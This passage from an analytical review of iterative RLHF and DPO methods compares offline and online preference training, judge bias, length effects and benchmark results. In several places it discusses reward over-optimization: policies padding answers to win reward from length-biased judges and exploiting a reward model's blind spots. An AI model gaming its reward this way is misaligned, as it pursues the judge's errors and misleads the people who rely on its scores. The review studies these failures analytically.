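| Hybrid | 2.67 | 2.46 | 67% | 66% | 263 |

With the same number of labels, the hybrid model scored 0.52 higher than offline DPO on the HH-RLHF prompts. This is the clearest evidence in the simulation that results depend on which responses the judge labels.

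But multi-step RSO scored 0.44 higher than DPO without any new labels. If gold rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the hybrid model's remaining lead of 0.08 corresponds to a win rate of about 52% against multi-step RSO. Most of the improvement over offline DPO could therefore be achieved by fitting a reward model to the original labels and using it to label new responses. With 5,000 prompts, random variation in the choice of prompts can hardly explain the difference between win rates of 63% and 67%, but a second training run with another random seed might still have changed it.

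Xiong and colleagues suspect that a learned reward model does so well because a reward function is simpler than a policy and so generalises better from the same data. They add that human labels are noisy too, since people agree only about 70% of the time. They still rank using a reward model below collecting fresh labels, because of the risk of over-optimization.

All the models scored lower on UltraFeedback. DPO's reward fell by 0.44, multi-step RSO's by 0.18 and the hybrid model's by 0.21. Xiong and colleagues interpret the smaller drops as robustness to unfamiliar prompts. The size of a single drop means little, because Bradley–Terry rewards can shift by an arbitrary constant from one prompt to the next. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes the constant, and the difference between the models remains. The hybrid model's lead over DPO grows from 0.52 to 0.75 on UltraFeedback,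 and multi-step RSO's grows from 0.44 to 0.70. However, the UltraFeedback prompts were unfamiliar only to the policies, since UltraRM-13B had trained on both datasets.

### Distance from the starting model

A high gold reward is less impressive if the model moved far from π₀ to get it. Xiong and colleagues therefore plotted gold reward against KL divergence from π₀, testing the hybrid models every 400 training steps. At any given divergence, the hybrid model and multi-step RSO had a higher gold reward than DPO or ordinary RSO. Each hybrid round's curve also lay entirely above the previous round's.

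As the coverage argument predicts, new comparisons raised the gold reward at a given distance, which the KL penalty had not done in Gao and colleagues' runs. But the curves for successive rounds don't isolate the effect of using new data, because the training set also grew from 25,000 pairs to about 51,000 and then 77,000. Only the comparison with offline DPO holds the number of labels fixed.

The ranking also held at different sampling temperatures, which control how varied the output is. At low temperatures, the model mostly picks its most probable words. The main results are for a temperature of 1.0. Every model did best at 0.7, though RSO scored about the same at 1.0. The hybrid model's advantage over multi-step RSO was larger at low temperatures, which Xiong and colleagues suggest may be a benefit of exploration.

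### Longer answers

Reward models often favour long responses, so a model can gain reward by padding its answers. The hybrid model's average response length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the increase in reward from round to round.

Length explains much less of the difference between methods. The final hybrid model's answers were only 9% longer than DPO's. RSO's answers were the longest, yet RSO gained only 0.10 over DPO, while multi-step RSO gained 0.44 with answers as long as DPO's. Length could help explain the narrow gap between the hybrid model and multi-step RSO, since the hybrid model's answers were about 10% longer. A comparison at equal length would have shown whether it does.

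### A second opinion from GPT-4

UltraRM-13B both labelled the training data and graded the results. If it wrongly favours confident-sounding advice, for example, the policies learn to give such advice and then score higher for it. The hybrid arm is especially vulnerable because UltraRM-13B labels the trained model's own responses, so its labels reinforce any features it overrates in them. *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* describes a worse version of this problem, in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and the resulting feedback reinforces the same errors. UltraRM-13B stayed fixed during the simulation, so its errors couldn't grow in this way, but gold reward can't reveal them.

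GPT-4 provided the only outside check, comparing each model's answers with DPO's on 100 prompts. Xiong and colleagues ran every comparison twice to reduce the effect of the order in which GPT-4 saw the answers, and told it to ignore length. A tie counted as half a win.

| Model, against DPO | HH-RLHF: wins, losses, ties | Score | UltraFeedback: wins, losses, ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSO | 36, 30, 34 | 0.53 | 25, 21, 54 | 0.52 |
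| Multi-step RSO | 37, 24, 39 | 0.57 | 35, 14, 51 | 0.60 |
| Hybrid | 42, 13, 45 | 0.65 | 25, 21, 54 | 0.59 |

On HH-RLHF, the hybrid model has a clear advantage over DPO. If the two were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 42 to 13 would occur about once in 9,000 tries. For multi-step RSO's 37 to 24 split, the same probability is about 12%, so that result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The hybrid and multi-step scores, 0.65 and 0.57, are also too close to distinguish with so few prompts, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.05 if the two sets of verdicts are independent.

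On UltraFeedback, multi-step RSO's 35 wins to 14 losses would be very unlikely by chance. The hybrid result is unusable as printed because its wins, losses and ties give a score of 0.52, but the reported score is 0.59, which requires about 18 more wins than losses. Two versions of the paper contain the same mismatch. The counts are identical to those in the RSO row, so most likely someone copied them into the wrong row, in which case 0.59 may well be right. If the counts are right instead, GPT-4's judgments show no clear difference between the hybrid model and DPO on unfamiliar prompts.

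The choice of prompts is unclear as well: Xiong and colleagues describe them as "a random sample of 100 hand-selected prompts".

No person judged any of the answers. One of the printed examples suggests why human judgments would have been worthwhile. A user housebreaking a puppy asks whether to scold it after an accident indoors. DPO's rambling answer recommends being firm but calm and not making the dog afraid. The hybrid model's answer is that the user should "definitely scold" the dog, perhaps with a loud noise, and it includes the non-word "byliance". One example isn't enough to rank the models, but a dog trainer might well have preferred DPO's answer, even though DPO had the lower average gold reward.

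### Methods from the theory that the simulation left out

Xiong and colleagues did not run DPO with the pessimistic penalty from their first theorem, because other researchers had already shown the benefits of pessimism, for example by training five reward models with different random seeds and using the lowest score. The offline results therefore come from ordinary DPO and RSO. An offline learner with the penalty might have come closer to the hybrid model or outperformed it.

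Xiong and colleagues left out the enhancer from Theorem 3 because they could not find a practical way to approximate it for a language model. Any benefit in the hybrid arm therefore came from labelling the current model's responses, without deliberately searching for uncertain ones.

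## Tests on full-size chat models

For their second experiment, Xiong and colleagues used a larger model and replaced the enhancer with a heuristic, best-of-8 sampling. They started from Zephyr-SFT, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on 200,000 ChatGPT conversations. In each of three rounds, they collected about 20,000 comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts, again using UltraRM-13B to judge the responses. They then ran DPO for two passes over all the comparisons collected so far, keeping η at 0.1.

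### Best-of-8 as exploration

The enhancer in Theorem 3 is designed to generate responses whose reward is uncertain. Best-of-n instead uses the highest-scoring of n responses from the current model as the enhancer's response. Xiong and colleagues argue that the enhancer should differ from the main agent as much as possible while keeping the KL divergence moderate, and that best-of-n roughly does this.

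The divergence has a simple formula. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's responses that score below it. An ordinary draw is equally likely to have any rank. All n draws rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n draws, and the average of log u over those draws is −1/n. This gives

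KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2. Tied scores make the true value smaller, so the formula gives an upper bound. By comparison, Xiong and colleagues cite a PPO run at Anthropic in which the model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded 25.

The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-8 makes no response more than eight times as likely as before. If the model writes an excellent answer once in 10,000 tries, one appears among the eight drafts for about one prompt in 1,250. Best-of-8 therefore does little to supply good answers that are missing from the data.

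This approach also uses the judge heavily. If UltraRM-13B ranked the drafts as well as labelling the pairs, it scored about 160,000 responses per round to produce 20,000 comparisons. Scoring that many responses is easy for a reward model but would be expensive with human raters.

### The AlpacaEval scores

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. A score of 50% means parity. The benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate to offset the judge's bias toward long answers. A regression estimates how much the difference in length affects the judge's choices, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. Xiong and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between the length-controlled version and human annotators.

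After three rounds, their model won 30.49% of comparisons before the correction for length and 24.17% after it, so length accounts for about a fifth of the uncorrected win rate. Xiong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM-13B gives higher scores to longer answers. Answers had also grown longer from round to round in the small-model test.

Xiong and colleagues compared the model with Zephyr-7B-beta, which the Zephyr project had trained with offline DPO on UltraFeedback. They also compared it with RAFT, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n responses. The iterated model overtook both in the second round. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists Zephyr-7B-beta at 13.1%, so the iterated model led the offline DPO baseline by about 11 points.

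This comparison is less controlled than the simulation. Zephyr-7B-beta learned from UltraFeedback's labels on responses by ChatGPT and several open models, while the iterated model learned from UltraRM-13B's labels on its own responses. Both the labels and the responses came from different sources, so the 11-point difference can't all be credited to training in rounds.

Xiong and colleagues give a higher figure, 34.79%, in their introduction. For this result they also used a stronger reward model, filtered the prompts heavily and added new prompts written by ChatGPT. These changes added 10.6 points, nearly as much as the lead over offline DPO. They didn't apply the same changes to an offline model, so the 34.79% doesn't isolate the effect of iteration.

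### An open recipe, and what happens with another judge

Dong and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, published *RLHF Workflow* in May 2024 with its code, data and models. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3-8B on open instruction data, then applied the method to it.

Dong and colleagues couldn't afford human labels, so they trained two kinds of model on public preference data. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores one response at a time. A pairwise preference model takes two responses and gives the probability that one is better. On RewardBench, a benchmark for such models, the pairwise model was more accurate on reasoning questions (94.7% against 86.4%) and about as good elsewhere. They still used the reward model for training, because ranking eight responses takes eight scores but up to 28 pairwise comparisons, and because a length penalty is easier to subtract from a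 score.

Each of three rounds used 20,000 new prompts. The model generated half its responses at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, and DPO trained on the best and worst responses for each prompt. The reference model stayed at π₀ with η = 0.1, but each round started from the previous round's weights. Starting from those weights halved the training time, and Dong and colleagues saw no loss in performance.

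| LLaMA-3-8B trained with | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Answer length | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 | – | 74.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | – | 79.8 | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 64.6 |
| Iterative DPO, length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Iterative DPO, UltraRM-13B as judge | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9 | 64.9 | 63.7 |

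Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark without length control. GSM8K tests school mathematics, MMLU general knowledge and HumanEval programming.

The bottom row is the most informative for the earlier paper because it replaces Dong and colleagues' own judge with UltraRM-13B, which had judged both of Xiong and colleagues' experiments. With UltraRM-13B, three rounds of training ended below offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and only slightly above it on Arena-Hard. The usefulness of fresh comparisons therefore depends on the judge that labels them. UltraRM-13B's scores correlated more strongly with length (0.19, against 0.06 for the new reward model), and its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was only 62.4%.

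The length penalty subtracted 0.001 from a response's reward for each character in the response. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 7 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard needs a length correction too.

On the academic tests, iteration added little to the gains from offline DPO. The GSM8K score rose by 5.6 points with offline DPO and by another 0.9 with iteration. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the effect of iteration is unclear because Dong and colleagues report two scores for the same iterated model, 60.4 and 62.2, one below and one above offline DPO's 61.8.

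In 2024, an AlpacaEval score of 31.3% put an 8-billion-parameter model just ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Dong and colleagues warned against taking these scores at face value. They could raise the AlpacaEval score to 44.84%, but performance on the academic tests then dropped significantly, so they chose the published model by having people read its answers. That model's score rose from 31.3% to 37.2% when the GPT-4 judge was configured differently.

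### Can an offline method recover the gain?

Iterative training usually uses a separate reward model to label the model's responses, while plain offline DPO has none. To find out how much this matters, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gave both methods the same labels. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on single-turn HH-RLHF conversations, with a larger reward model as the gold judge. Their iterative DPO fitted a preference model to the original comparisons and used it to label eight new responses per prompt. Xiong and colleagues would call this offline because it collected no new gold labels.

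After three rounds, the iterative method still had a higher average win rate than offline DPO (72.7% against 63.3%). This agrees with the simulation result for multi-step RSO, where most of the improvement also came without new labels.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai then tried to get the benefit without generating any responses. Their method, preference distillation, first fits a preference model to the original pairs. For each pair, this model estimates a probability p̂ that the winner really is better. DPO treats every label as certain, whereas preference distillation trains the policy towards the target

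t = α + (1 − α)p̂,

where α sets how much weight the original label keeps. In the puppy example, the judge prefers the plan 57% of the time, so 43% of single labels favour the stock reply. DPO takes each of those labels at full strength. An accurate preference model would supply 0.57 every time, which removes the noise without adding new information about the judge.

The separate reward model also learned preferences better than DPO did from the same data. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained both on randomly flipped labels, DPO's policy could memorise the labels, while the reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. This supports Xiong and colleagues' suspicion that a reward function is simpler to learn than a policy.

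| Method | Win rate | With 30% of labels flipped | With 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| Preference distillation | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With clean labels, distillation recovered half of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO and took about a third of the extra time. Zhang, Zhou and Cai call the two methods comparable, which is generous because iterative DPO still scored nearly 5 points higher. Their case is stronger when labels are noisy. Iterative DPO picks the responses that its preference model ranks highest and lowest, then treats that ranking as certain. With a bad enough preference model, it produced a much worse policy than offline DPO did.

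Distillation raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from offline DPO's 15.1% to 17.6% on Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% on Llama-3-8B. Both increases are much smaller than the 9 points that Dong and colleagues gained from iteration, though their judge was trained on much more preference data.

### Does deliberate exploration help at equal cost?

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, drop the Bradley–Terry assumption and look for a policy that no other policy beats under the KL penalty. This allows for circular preferences. They prove that INPO, an iterative method that samples only from its current policy, can need exponentially many samples in the worst case, on the order of e^(1/(4η)). With η = 0.0025, the default in their experiments, that is about 10⁴³. Yet INPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.6% to 45.8% on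 AlpacaEval 2 in three rounds. The worst case assumes that the starting model almost never writes the responses that matter, which evidently wasn't true here.

Their own practical method, DENPO, trains a second policy in each round as an explorer. The explorer learns to favour responses whose probability rose most in the main policy's latest update. If π′ is the main policy before the update and π the one after it, the Gibbs formula gives the ideal explorer as

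π′ · (π/π′)^(1/b), normalised,

where b is the strength of the explorer's own KL penalty. For b below 1, the explorer goes further in the direction the main policy has just moved. This is extrapolation rather than a search for uncertain responses, so DENPO's results say little about the enhancer in Theorem 3.

Both methods trained for three rounds on 20,000 prompts each, with the same reward model as judge. Averaged over three training runs, the best DENPO setting scored 47.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo judging, against 45.8% for the best INPO setting. With GPT-4o mini judging, the scores were 58.3% and 53.7%. (They are not comparable with the 2024 table, in which Dong and colleagues give the same untrained Llama model 22.9%.)

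DENPO took 15.9 GPU-hours per round and INPO only 7.2, so Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for six rounds to make the totals similar. INPO then used 45.9 hours and DENPO 47.9. The extra rounds hurt INPO, which fell to 37.8% with GPT-4 Turbo judging, while DENPO scored 46.5%. But anyone monitoring the INPO run would have stopped it earlier, and its best checkpoint scored 45.2%. DENPO beat that checkpoint by 1.3 points with GPT-4 Turbo judging and 3.8 with GPT-4o mini, in a single run of each method. The explorer may give a small advantage at equal compute. There is stronger evidence that DENPO is more stable. At the most aggressive step size, INPO ended below the untrained model in all three runs, while DENPO stayed well above it.

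Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the theory in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They turn each response into a list of 512 numbers by averaging the language model's internal activations, then compute the same uncertainty √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) that appears in Xiong and colleagues' proofs. They add a bonus based on this uncertainty to the DPO objective. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% for plain DPO run for the same number of rounds. They don't report a comparison at equal compute.

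The uncertainty probably didn't produce this gain. The training formula adds the scaled uncertainty, typically about 0.02, inside a sigmoid. Because this term doesn't depend on the weights being trained, it can only change how strongly the bonus pushes on each pair, and for a typical pair the change is at most about 2%. The rest of the bonus raises the probability of responses the model has already sampled, and this probably produced most of the gain.

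Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested which responses to compare. Pairing two responses from the current model gave an average reward of 0.21 after three rounds. Pairing a response from the previous round's model with one from π₀, much as the hybrid arm of the simulation did, gave −2.63. These results favour the simpler procedure that Kim and colleagues analysed.

### More rounds, and the pull towards the start

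INPO's decline after its best checkpoint raises the question of whether repeated rounds worsen over-optimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines this in simulations with a gold reward model. Over-optimization decreased over successive rounds as the learned reward models came closer to the gold one, but it never disappeared. The gains began to level off after three rounds.

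That improvement depends on the reward model getting better between rounds. The reward models in the Zephyr run and in *RLHF Workflow* stayed fixed, so any errors they had in the first round remained in the third.

In the same simulations, restarting each round from the base policy, as Xiong and colleagues did in their small-model test, was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Dong and colleagues saw no harm in continuing from the latest weights, but they ran only three rounds and kept π₀ as the reference. They reported a length-controlled score of 26.4% for Snorkel AI's model, whose reference moved with each round. That is slightly above the Zephyr run's 24.17%, but the two projects used different starting models and judges, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the reference should move.

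All three 2026 papers keep the KL penalty, usually at a setting below 0.1. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried η at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, adjusting the bonus to match, and the final win rates under their training judge were 92.3%, 92.8% and 92.1%. According to Dong and colleagues' comparison of training methods, Meta combined rejection sampling, DPO and PPO for its Llama 3 chat models in 2024.
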